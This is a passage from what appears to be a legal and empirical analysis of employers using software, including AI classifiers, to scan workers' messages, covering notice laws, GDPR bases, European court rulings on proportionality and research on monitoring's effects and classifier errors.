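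Niezna and Davidov acknowledge that workers' consent is not entirely free and suggest procedures that would make it more meaningful. The law could require a separate document in plain language, access to an independent adviser, a cooling-off period of perhaps 10 or 30 days, and a register of such agreements that the employer sends to a union or public agency. These safeguards suit optional tools, such as an AI coach that analyses a worker's own drafts, better than compulsory scanning.

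### Laws that require notice

Several jurisdictions regulate monitoring mainly by making employers disclose it.

| Jurisdiction | When employers must give notice | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| New York | At hiring, with the employee's acknowledgement, and on a posted notice | That they may monitor calls, email and internet use at any time and by any lawful means |
| Connecticut | In writing before monitoring, and on a posted notice | The types of monitoring they may use |
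| Delaware | On each day of email or internet use, or once with acknowledgement | That they monitor phone, email or internet use |
| Ontario | In a standing written policy, for firms with 25 or more employees | Whether, how and in what circumstances they monitor, and how they may use the information |
| New South Wales | Normally 14 days before monitoring starts | The kind and method of surveillance, its start date, whether it is continuous and whether it is ongoing |

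The monitoring laws of New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Ontario require employers to give notice, but not to show that they need the monitoring. Ontario's statute expressly preserves employers' freedom to use the information they collect. Connecticut allows monitoring without notice if an employer reasonably suspects illegal conduct and expects to find evidence of it.

The New York wording covers both Aware's sentiment labels and a spot check of one mailbox, so an employee who reads the notice learns almost nothing about which the firm uses. Ontario's rule is more informative because the policy must state purposes. The New South Wales Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 imposes more substantive limits. An employer needs a magistrate's authority for covert surveillance, must monitor computers in line with a policy that staff know about, and may not block an email merely because it concerns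 industrial matters. The employer may still scan every message if it has given proper notice.

A report by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposes filling this gap by amending Australia's Fair Work Act to require that monitoring be "fair and reasonable", according to Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026). Workers could then take complaints to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. California already combines notice with a similar test. According to Baker McKenzie, the employer's purposes must not surprise employees, and since January 2026 employers there have had to assess the risks before processing the content of personal emails sent over company systems.

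### The three steps of legitimate interest

European employers that cannot use consent usually turn to legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), which the board issued for consultation, explain how to apply it. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, an employer can use this basis only if it pursues a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the worker's interests and rights do not override it.

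Few employers fail the first step. Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union had just accepted that a purely commercial interest can qualify. The case concerned the Dutch tennis association's sale of its members' details to sponsors. The interest must still be lawful and real, so an employer could cite recent leaks of client data, but not a vague idea that the messages might one day be useful.

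Necessity is harder to show. In the tennis case, the court observed that the association could have asked its members before passing on their data. For workplaces, the Article 29 Working Party advised employers to choose the least intrusive method and aim it at a specific risk. For example, a firm that can block a forbidden website should do that rather than record everyone's browsing. Software that scans outgoing email for confidential data will sometimes flag innocent messages and expose them to an investigator. The Working Party therefore recommended that employers tell staff which rules the software applies and warn the sender before a suspicious message leaves, so that the sender can cancel it.

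The last step weighs the employer's interest against the effect on workers, taking into account how much the monitoring reveals and what workers could reasonably expect. An employer must repeat all three steps for each purpose. A firm that scans messages for threats after an assault in the office has a stronger case than one that runs the same messages through a sentiment classifier to find out whether staff are unhappy about bonuses, which an anonymous survey would usually show.

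Under the GDPR, workers can object to processing based on legitimate interest. The employer must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the worker's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the legitimate interest test for a short list of purposes. For example, an organisation that needs to process data to detect crime no longer has to weigh that purpose against the worker's interests, though it must still show that the processing is necessary.

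The weakness of this basis is that employers judge for themselves whether they meet the test, and often nobody outside the firm reads the written assessment until a worker complains. Even so, the employer has to give a reason that a regulator or court can later examine, which an American employer relying on consent generally does not have to do.

### Article 88 and the teachers of Hesse

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU member states adopt "more specific rules" for employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. Those rules must include suitable measures to protect workers' dignity, interests and rights, with particular attention to transparency, transfers within corporate groups and monitoring systems.

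The leading case, C-34/21, began when schools in Hesse streamed lessons by video during the COVID-19 pandemic. The education ministry required consent from pupils or their parents but not from teachers, and the teachers' staff committee sued. The ministry argued that it did not need the teachers' consent because Hesse's law allowed employers to process staff data when necessary for the employment relationship.

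In *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that national employment rules must add something to the GDPR and contain the safeguards that Article 88 requires. Hesse's provision appeared only to repeat the GDPR's general rule that an employer may process data needed to perform a contract. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether the provision met the requirements. If it did not, the German court had to disregard it unless it could serve as the legal basis for a legal duty or a public task. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the teachers had to consent.

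Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) is a nearly identical clause for employers. The judgment concerned only Hesse's provisions, so the headline of Foitzick's *CJEU declares parts of Germany´s BDSG invalid* overstates it, but the reasoning puts the federal clause in serious doubt. Days after the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner called for a dedicated federal law on employee data, as DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports. Two federal ministries circulated a draft in October 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed the following month, before parliament could consider it.

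German workers are still protected after the ruling, because the GDPR applies directly where a national rule fails. A private employer that used to cite section 26 to justify monitoring messages can cite legitimate interest instead, but must then carry out the three steps. The judgment matters more for legislatures, because a statute that merely allows "necessary" monitoring does not satisfy Article 88. A statute that limited who may read flagged messages, and for how long, would have a better chance.

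### Employment grounds in China and India

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has no general legitimate-interest ground. Article 13 lets employers process data without consent when this is necessary for human resources management under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. Chinese labour law requires employers to discuss important workplace rules with staff or their representatives and to publicise them. An employer that buys monitoring software without adopting such rules cannot easily use the human resources ground.

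India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gives employers more latitude. Section 7 permits processing "for the purposes of employment" or to protect the employer from loss or liability, citing corporate espionage and trade secrets as examples. The clause has no balancing test and would cover most scanning for leaks. The Act's notice requirement and right of access both depend on consent, so a worker monitored on the employment ground appears to get neither notice nor access. These provisions take effect in May 2027 under rules issued in November 2025.

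### Rules that require firms to monitor

In finance, employers must keep some staff messages whether or not anyone consents. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep communications about their "business as such" for at least three years. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, also requires them to review correspondence with the public and internal messages about their securities business. Firms may decide how much to review according to risk, but merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

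MiFID II, a 2014 EU directive, requires investment firms to record calls and electronic messages connected with client orders or with trading on the firm's own account. This includes conversations meant to lead to a trade, even if the trade never happens. Firms must keep the records for five years, or seven if a regulator asks, and check them periodically, in proportion to the risk. They must also take reasonable steps to stop staff from using private devices that the firm cannot record. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation separately requires firms to detect and report suspicious orders and transactions. Messages can help show what a trader intended, but this duty mainly concerns trades, so it provides weaker support for scanning chats than the recording rules do.

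Regulators have imposed heavy penalties for gaps in these records. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because staff, including managers, had discussed business over WhatsApp, text messages and personal email. The bank paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. By September 2024 the SEC had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms for similar failures, and the CFTC had added more than $1 billion. In January 2025, twelve more firms agreed to pay the SEC $63 million. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem fined Morgan Stanley £5.4 million in 2023 because its energy traders had used WhatsApp on their own phones. These firms were penalised for missing records and poor supervision, not for failing to run a sentiment classifier over messages they had properly kept.

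### How far a legal duty reaches

The GDPR accepts a legal duty as a basis only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. As the CJEU noted in the Hesse case, that law must also determine the purpose of the processing, serve the public interest and be proportionate. An SEC rule is not EU or member state law, so if an American broker-dealer's Frankfurt office collects chats to satisfy the SEC, it needs another basis, most likely legitimate interest.

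A valid legal duty also justifies only the processing needed to comply with it. Suppose a European bank has 10,000 employees, of whom 600 handle client orders or trade for the bank. The recording rules justify capturing the relevant conversations of those 600 and checking them for breaches, but not recording the other 9,400 employees. If a trader complains about a bonus in a recorded channel, the bank may be unable to avoid capturing the complaint, but it does not need to score the trader's mood to comply with MiFID II. A classifier that detects threats needs its own justification because its purpose is staff safety.

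Compliance officers have a reasonable objection to such a tight limit. They cannot know in advance which chats will turn to business, traders who want to hide something will choose a channel the bank does not record, and a gap in the records can cost millions. This objection supports recording all the work channels of the 600, including some private talk, because the bank cannot reliably separate work from private talk while recording. The bank can choose which analyses to run later, however, so the objection does not support applying every available classifier to the recordings.

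Many employers cite broader duties, such as preventing harassment or keeping personal data secure. The laws behind these duties usually require a result or reasonable precautions and leave the method to the employer. If training, a complaints procedure and access controls are enough to comply, the employer does not need to scan every chat and must justify the scanning as a legitimate interest instead. The Article 29 Working Party's examples of processing under a legal duty, calculating tax and administering salaries, were much more modest. It also advised employers to test monitoring for proportionality whatever legal basis they use.

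## How courts test whether monitoring is proportionate

A European employer with a lawful basis for monitoring must still keep it proportionate. The monitoring must serve a legitimate aim, be needed for that aim, and burden workers no more than the aim justifies. Courts have worked out what this means mainly in disputes over workers dismissed because of what the employer saw. Data protection law requires employers to reason similarly in advance, in a written impact assessment.

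### Bărbulescu's messages

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in the Bucharest office of a private company, which asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company's rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring. In the summer of 2007, the company circulated a notice about a colleague it had dismissed, partly for private use of the internet, phone and photocopier. The notice read, "Your misconduct will be carefully monitored and punished!" Bărbulescu signed it between 3 and 13 July, and the company was recording his messages in real time from 5 July.

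On the afternoon of 13 July, the company summoned him, showed him charts suggesting that he used the internet more than his colleagues did, and asked him to explain. He replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes after the first summons, the company confronted him with 45 pages of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. Five messages came from a separate personal account. The company dismissed him on 1 August.

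Two Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The first reasoned that once Bărbulescu had denied any private use, the company could verify this only by reading the messages. In January 2016 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by six votes to one, that Romania had not breached Article 8 of the European Convention. The chamber noted that the company had monitored only Messenger and had opened the messages after he said they concerned work. The court's Grand Chamber, which reconsiders important cases, reversed that ruling in September 2017 by eleven votes to six.

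The Romanian government had argued that the ban on personal use and the notice left Bărbulescu's messages with no private element. The Grand Chamber held that he still had a right to privacy despite the ban, and that employers may restrict that right only as far as necessary, though it did not decide how much privacy he could reasonably have expected. An employer that bans private chats therefore still has to justify reading them.

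Because the employer was a private company, the court examined whether Romanian courts had protected Bărbulescu from it. The court gave states wide discretion over how to regulate workplace privacy, since only six of the 34 countries surveyed had explicit rules on it. But it required national courts to consider six factors.

| Factor | What national courts must examine | What the Romanian courts had failed to establish |
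|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whether the employer told the worker clearly and in advance about the monitoring | Whether Bărbulescu knew before 5 July that the company might monitor his messages, and how |
| Extent | Whether the employer monitored the flow of messages or their content, how many, for how long, and who saw the results | How seriously the recording of all his messages intruded on him |
| Reasons | Whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content | What specific aim justified such strict monitoring |
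| Less intrusive means | Whether the employer could have achieved its aim without reading the full content | Whether the company had such an option |
| Consequences | How the monitoring affected the worker, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim | Whether dismissal, the most severe penalty, was too harsh a result |
| Safeguards | What protected the worker, especially from an employer opening messages without warning | When the company had opened the messages |

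Workers must also be able to take their case to a court that can check these factors. One Romanian court had given damage to IT systems, illegal activity online and leaks of trade secrets as reasons for monitoring. The Grand Chamber called these risks theoretical, because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them.

Although Bărbulescu won, the court awarded him only €1,365 in costs. He had claimed almost €60,000 for lost wages and €200,000 for other harm. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to examine his case properly, but this did not prove that he should have kept his job. Schreiner (2018), in *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit*, writes that the court held the surveillance unlawful and the evidence unusable, but this overstates the judgment.

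The six dissenting judges thought the Romanian courts had weighed the interests well enough. They noted that the monitoring was short, that only people involved in the disciplinary case saw the messages, and that Bărbulescu had lied about them. They also argued that he could have sued for damages or complained under data protection law. The legal scholar Chatzinikolaou (2017) wrote that the ruling relieved people who feared the 2016 decision had given up workplace privacy, but that its value depended on the court's grounds. Those grounds are largely procedural, so the Romanian courts might well have satisfied the Grand Chamber if they had examined all six factors and still sided with the company.

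### Hidden cameras in a supermarket

Two years later, in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted monitoring that the employer had not told staff about. A supermarket manager near Barcelona had found losses of more than €82,000 over five months. The manager told staff about new cameras at the entrances and exits but not about hidden ones above the tills, which filmed employees stealing goods and letting customers and colleagues leave without paying. The supermarket dismissed 14 people, and five took their case to the court.

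Spanish law required the employer to tell the workers about the cameras, and in 2018 a chamber of the court found a breach of Article 8. The Grand Chamber reversed that ruling by 14 votes to three, according to *EIT* (2019), a notice from the Finnish Bar Association. The Grand Chamber adapted the six factors to video and held that notifying workers is only one of them. If an employer does not notify them, the other safeguards matter more, and only an overriding need to protect significant interests can excuse the omission.

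The supermarket met that standard because the losses were large and suggested that several employees were acting together, so telling any of them could have defeated the purpose. The cameras covered the area around the tills and ran for ten days. Only the manager, the company's lawyer and a union representative watched the recordings before the staff learned of them. The judges stressed that the "slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing would not justify covert filming. Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees' Privacy* (2019) notes that the court also held the workers' failure to use data protection remedies against them. Only the dissenters had relied on that argument in Bărbulescu.

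The court also held that the privacy workers can expect depends on where they are. They can expect the most in toilets and cloakrooms, a high degree in closed offices, and much less where customers can see them. A private chat is more like a closed office than a checkout, so an employer that secretly scanned chats would need stronger reasons than one that filmed a shop floor. It would also find it harder to limit the search to one kind of conduct.

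National courts can also limit the harm by restricting which data the employer may use. In Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal (2022), a drug company had dismissed a sales representative using GPS data from his company car. A Portuguese appeal court relied only on the distances he had driven, and the European court then found no breach, by four votes to three.

### Germany's requirement of concrete suspicion

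German courts apply a firmer rule to the most intrusive tools. According to Schreiner, an IT firm emailed its staff in April 2015 that it would log all internet traffic and invited anyone who disagreed to object, but nobody did. The firm then put a keylogger, which records every keystroke, on a web developer's computer and took regular screenshots. The firm found that he had been programming and playing a game and handling emails for his father's business. He admitted to at most three hours on the game over several months and ten minutes a day on the emails. The firm dismissed him, but he won in every court that heard the case, partly because the courts would not accept the keylogger records as evidence.

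The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) calls the keylogger a massive intrusion in its *Jahresbericht 2017*. An employer may use one only if concrete facts point to a crime or another serious breach of duty by the worker. It may not record keystrokes in the hope of finding something, and staff do not consent merely by failing to object. The court was more permissive about milder checks, and employers might not need any suspicion for open, preventive monitoring that follows abstract criteria and singles nobody out. Schreiner reports that the court would have allowed the firm to check browser history on that basis.

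In January 2019 the same court let an employer examine files on a work computer without suspicion of wrongdoing, according to Mondaq's *Search Of A Company Computer By The Employer*. The employer had to act openly and leave alone any files marked "private". Schreiner advises employers to monitor only browser history or message flow unless they suspect a crime, and to rely on random checks or a specific, documented suspicion.

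It is unclear how German courts would treat AI that scans chats. Like a keylogger, a classifier continuously processes everything a worker sends, though a keylogger is more intrusive in that it also captures passwords and sentences the writer deletes before sending. But a classifier can fit the court's description of a milder check if the employer announces it, applies the same criteria to everyone and uses it to prevent misconduct. A classifier that only flags threats is therefore easier to defend than one that gives every worker a running score.

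### Fifteen minutes without a keystroke

On 19 December 2024 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a small real estate company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, though the company had not used a keylogger. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* reports that the company used software to track the working time and productivity of some remote staff from September 2021 to October 2022. The software recorded a worker as inactive after three to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse use, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). Two cameras also continuously recorded images and sound in work and recreation areas.

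Privacy Laws & Business' *France* identifies the software as Time Doctor. The CNIL withheld the company's name because the company had few employees, but published the decision partly to inform workers elsewhere who might face similar monitoring.

The CNIL objected that the software could not reliably measure working time, because people also work during phone calls and meetings. Even if the employer's aim is serious, it is hard to call a tool necessary when it does not measure what the employer wants to know. A sentiment classifier has the same weakness if an employer uses it to measure commitment, since a committed employee may write many annoyed messages. The software also took regular screenshots, which could capture private messages. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the GDPR articles cited in the decision include the rule against collecting more data than necessary and the duty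 to assess risks in advance.

Employers must also justify monitoring that does not cover the text of messages. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the regional government of Lombardy €50,000 over its logs of employees' email traffic and web browsing. Monitoring the flow of messages is less intrusive than reading them, but the logs still show who writes to whom and how often.

### What an impact assessment must contain

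The Article 29 Working Party listed nine criteria for judging when processing is risky enough to need an impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, and advised that meeting two is usually enough. AI that scans all of a large firm's chats meets at least four, because it monitors people systematically, operates on a large scale, evaluates individuals and affects employees, who have less power than their employer.

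The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the employer relies on. It must also examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to workers, and set out measures to reduce them. For a chat scanner, a description useful to a regulator would name the channels covered, the categories the software looks for, its error rates and the people who can open a flagged message.

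A firm with a data protection officer must seek that officer's advice. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of workers or their representatives. If the risks remain high despite the planned safeguards, the firm must consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give advice, or 14 in complex cases. The firm must review the assessment when the risks change, for example if it tells a language model that was looking for threats to look for complaints about managers too.

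Regulators enforce the duty to carry out an impact assessment even in small cases. CNIL's published list of sanctions includes a €5,000 fine in a camera case where one of the breaches was the lack of an assessment. But employers do not have to publish the assessment, so, like the legitimate interest test, it often gets no outside scrutiny.

Britain has kept these requirements and remains bound by the European Convention, so British courts take Bărbulescu into account. The ICO's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers says employers should consult workers or their representatives unless they have a good reason not to, and should record that reason. It also warns that people expect more privacy when they work from home.

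The ICO accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. It expects senior managers to authorise the monitoring, limit how long it lasts and avoid capturing communications that workers would reasonably regard as private. That last condition would rule out most covert scanning of private chats, even when the employer's justification is as strong as it was in the Spanish supermarket case.

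### A harassment scanner for 10,000 people

Suppose a firm of 10,000 people wants AI to scan every chat for harassment, including private ones. The firm can easily give notice by telling staff in advance that software will process the text of their messages, what counts as harassment and who will see a flagged message. It could not justify secrecy as the supermarket did, because scanning that everyone knows about may deter harassers.

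The extent of the monitoring is much harder to defend. The software would process the content of every message from every employee, with no end date. People would see only the flagged messages, but how many innocent messages they read would depend on how often the classifier is wrong. If staff send 500,000 messages a day and 100 are harassing, a classifier that catches 80 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest would send reviewers about 580 messages a day, of which about 500 would be innocent. Over 250 working days, reviewers would read about 125,000 innocent messages, or more than 12 per employee.

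The firm has a serious reason to scan its chats, because harassment can do great harm and the victim's private life also deserves protection. But after Bărbulescu, it should be able to point to complaints, survey results or past cases involving those chats. It would also need some evidence that scanning reduces harassment.

A court would probably decide the case on whether the firm could use less intrusive means, because several are available. If the firm has never tried them, it will struggle to explain why it must start by monitoring everyone's private messages.

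The consequences for the sender depend on what the firm does with a flag. A private check on whether the recipient wants help affects the sender much less than a disciplinary case. If managers also search the flagged messages for complaints about bonuses, the firm is no longer using the results for its stated aim. The firm could hide names until a reviewer confirms a problem, delete all scores for unflagged messages and let senders contest a flag. These safeguards could decide a close case in the firm's favour, but they cannot justify a system the firm doesn't need.

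If the firm scanned only public channels, it would probably win because the monitoring was limited. Someone who posts to a channel with 500 members expects colleagues to read the post, much as a cashier expects customers to be watching. But harassers often prefer private messages, and a judge who thought the scanner would miss most harassment might doubt that it justified even a small intrusion.

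When the firm searches messages after a complaint, its reasons are decisive. A credible complaint against a named colleague gives the firm the concrete suspicion that German law requires. The firm can limit the search to messages between the two people over the relevant weeks, and may not need to search at all if the complainant supplies copies. Judges could disagree about whether the firm may also search the accused person's chats with others. Those chats might reveal a pattern of harassment, but they also include private conversations with people who have made no complaint.

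A reporting button lets recipients send a message to a reviewer, and Microsoft Teams already offers one. It would easily pass the proportionality test because it is the least intrusive of the four options, and courts would compare the others with it. Its main weakness is that it relies on people's willingness to report, and someone whose manager is harassing them may be afraid to.

Suppose an anonymous survey then finds that 400 employees experienced harassment in chats last year, but only 40 pressed the button. One judge might conclude that the button failed and allow the firm to scan private chats, perhaps for three months in the division with the most incidents. Another might expect the firm to first find out why people didn't report, and to let them report to someone outside their chain of management. Both judges would be applying the less-intrusive-means factor correctly. They might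 also disagree about how much weight to give to software processing messages that no person reads.

On these assumptions, a firm would probably lose if it began by scanning every private chat, but would have a fair chance if it had first tried the button, measured its failure and then run a limited trial.

### Whether the test is too vague

An employer could study all these cases and still not know whether its own system is lawful, because the six factors have no fixed weights and the things courts compare have no common unit. In a 1988 case about trade between states, US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia complained that this kind of balancing was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

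The Strasbourg cases support this complaint. The Grand Chamber reversed the chamber's decision in both Bărbulescu and López Ribalda, ruling for the worker in the first and for the state, whose courts had upheld the dismissals, in the second. The judges in Bărbulescu disagreed about whether the company's notice had given enough warning. Bărbulescu waited ten years for a final answer, but an employer has to decide before it switches the software on. This uncertainty may lead a cautious firm to give up a useful system, and a less scrupulous firm can write a plausible justification for almost any monitoring.

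The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has argued that judges can weigh an intrusion against its aim without a common unit, by grading the intrusion and the importance of the aim as light, moderate or serious and comparing the grades. Reading everyone's private chats to gauge morale is a serious intrusion for a fairly light aim, so it is disproportionate. Judges will still disagree when the grades are equal, as they may be when the aim is to address harassment.

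The courts have also settled several points beyond the list of factors. Employers should normally give notice before they start monitoring, need stronger reasons to read messages than to count them, and may not film workers covertly on the slightest suspicion. In Germany, they need concrete suspicion before they install a keylogger. Courts must also do more than state the test. The Romanian appeal court had listed necessity and proportionality among the governing principles, but the Grand Chamber called its reasoning "somewhat formal and theoretical" because it had not applied them to the facts.

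Clear rules can permit too much monitoring or too little. New York's notice law is easy to follow because it permits almost any monitoring that an employer discloses. A complete ban on reading private chats would be just as clear, but it would stop a firm from investigating a credible complaint of harassment. Germany's suspicion requirement is a better model because it sets a definite rule for the most intrusive tools and leaves balancing for the rest. Regulators could do the same for chat scanners, for example by requiring employers to try a reporting system first and to publish how many innocent messages their reviewers read.

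## What monitoring does to performance, stress and candour

Whether monitoring is proportionate depends partly on what it achieves and how much it harms workers. Researchers have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s, often in call centres and laboratories, where employers or experimenters tracked speed and output. On average, monitored workers are somewhat more stressed than unmonitored ones and perform about as well. Researchers have much less evidence about software that reads messages.

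### Performance and stress

Ravid, White and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies covering 73 samples and 17,512 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), a preliminary version of their work. They compared monitored and unmonitored groups where a study had both, and otherwise compared different kinds of monitoring, such as more and less transparent ones. Siegel, König and Lazar combined 70 samples from much the same field of research in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (2022).

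Both teams reported effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The table shows their estimates for the presence of monitoring, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, preliminary | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
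| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Feeling that privacy was invaded | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | No estimate |
| Counterproductive behaviour | No separate estimate | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

A correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is small. If half of all workers were highly stressed, roughly 55% of monitored workers would be, compared with 45% of unmonitored ones. But if monitoring caused all of that difference, a firm of 10,000 people would have about 1,000 more highly stressed employees if it monitored everyone than if it monitored no one.

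Ravid and colleagues found a small gain of 0.11 when they counted only how well people did their assigned tasks. The figure was 0.20 where employers monitored for safety or record-keeping, and −0.05 where they gave no reason. However, in their final version, which covered 94 samples, they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. An employer that wants to justify monitoring on productivity grounds would therefore need evidence from its own workplace.

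The evidence on stress is more consistent. Ravid and colleagues found that people had better attitudes to work when monitoring was transparent and less invasive, but tended to find it stressful whatever form it took. Giving notice, as European courts normally require, may therefore make monitoring more acceptable without making it less stressful.

Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in real workplaces and none in laboratories. Laboratory studies may miss the effect because they are short and nobody's job depends on them. In one study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But most workplace studies did not assign monitoring at random, so some of the extra stress may come from the kinds of jobs that employers choose to monitor.

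Neither meta-analysis isolates the effect of reading workers' messages. Ravid and colleagues class tracking personal emails as one of the most invasive kinds of monitoring, but they group it with biometric sensors. Siegel and colleagues did not separate messages from other data, and half of the studies they analysed date from 2009 or earlier.

### Rule-breaking

Employers also monitor staff to prevent misconduct, but Siegel and colleagues found slightly more misconduct, including time-wasting online, among monitored workers. This might only mean that employers monitor places where staff already misbehave. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that the monitored ones were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. To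 test whether monitoring was the cause, they then gave 200 other employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, after telling half that they would be under electronic surveillance. Those who expected surveillance cheated more.

Monitored participants were also more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The researchers think this weakened people's own sense of responsibility. Monitored participants cheated less if the experimenters treated them respectfully and paid the reward they had promised.

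Thiel and colleagues' article for managers gives no effect sizes. The survey covered workplace monitoring in general, and the experiment used set tasks, so neither shows what happens when software reads messages. The researchers also accept that monitoring can deter specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers, when people know they will be caught and punished. A scanner that looks only for threats and leads to a quick response is more like that kind of monitoring than one that scores everything a worker writes.

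### Software compared with human monitors

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on whether people react differently to monitoring by software than by a human. In one, 157 students met in groups on Zoom to think of themes for an amusement park. The researchers told them that either a research assistant or an AI would follow their conversation and shared document. The "AI Technology Feed" in the meeting was really a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, the monitor told each group to come up with more ideas.

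The students then worked alone on a similar task. Those who believed an AI was monitoring them produced 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by a person. About 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the other group. Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people and made the two monitors behave more alike. The averages were 6.2 ideas with the AI monitor and 7.7 with the human one.

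In another experiment, 107 people recalled times when software had monitored them and times when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomous under the software and more inclined to resist it. Finally, 814 people imagined working in a call centre that analysed a sample of their sales calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, those who imagined software doing the analysis rated their autonomy at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 for those who imagined a human doing it. When the purpose was to help them improve, the difference was not statistically significant.

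The Zoom and call-centre experiments involved communications, but not private chats between colleagues. Neither had an unmonitored group, so they show only how monitoring by software compares with monitoring by a human.

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found the opposite in five experiments. Participants accepted tracking more readily when technology did it without human involvement, because they worried less about being judged. Schlund and Zitek suggest that purpose explains much of the difference, since the earlier experiments involved tracking meant to help people. A worker might well prefer software for private feedback on a draft and a person for a decision about discipline. Products such as Purview combine the two.

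People may also change how they write when they know that software will judge their writing. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, telling some that ChatGPT would grade their captions and the rest that a human would. The ChatGPT group spent less time on their captions but wrote longer ones, averaging 251 characters compared with 229. Their captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse than captions of the same length from the other group. People in the ChatGPT group were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, as measured mainly by whether they pasted in text. Participants expected their captions to be graded, so the results may not apply to conversation.

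Workers already monitored by such systems report similar reactions. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) reports a three-wave survey of 435 European online crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks over the internet. Algorithmic surveillance was associated with lower trust, less perceived fairness and more concern about privacy. Van Zoonen and colleagues report that these effects were stronger when the surveillance took workers' behaviour out of context.

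### How often software misreads feelings

A system that misreads messages is less useful to the employer and exposes more innocent workers to scrutiny. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion-detection models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half of the tweets had many features of African American Vernacular English, and only African American annotators who spoke the dialect labelled the emotions in those tweets. SpanEmo, a widely used model, wrongly found anger in 25% of non-angry tweets in General American English and in 60% of those in the African American dialect. An employer that ranked staff by anger scores could therefore penalise some of them for their dialect.

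Other tests found errors in judging opinion and sarcasm. In *Large Language Models' Accuracy in Emulating Human Experts' Evaluation of Public Sentiments* (2025), a language model agreed with human evaluators on 61% of longer social media posts about heated tobacco and 57% of shorter ones. In most disagreements, the model labelled a post neutral or irrelevant when the evaluators saw a positive or negative opinion. *Sarc7* (2025), a test of sarcasm detection, reports a score of 35% on self-deprecating sarcasm with the better of two prompting methods, compared with 87% for humans. The gap on deadpan sarcasm was only five percentage points.

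Newer models would probably do better, although employers may keep using older classifiers. None of these tests used work chats, where colleagues rely on shared history. If someone jokes about burning the place down after every bonus round, a colleague who has heard the joke before will read it differently from a system that receives only that one message.

Writers may also disagree with the software. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) describes an experiment that showed social media users an analysis of the emotions in their own messages. About 58% appreciated it, but others disputed its accuracy, and one said, "I did not think I was being negative". The software may still have been right, since a message can sound harsher than its writer intended. The effect on the recipient matters a great deal when an employer is trying to detect harassment, but a label based on tone may be a poor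 guide to morale, which depends on what the writer feels.

### Evidence of benefits

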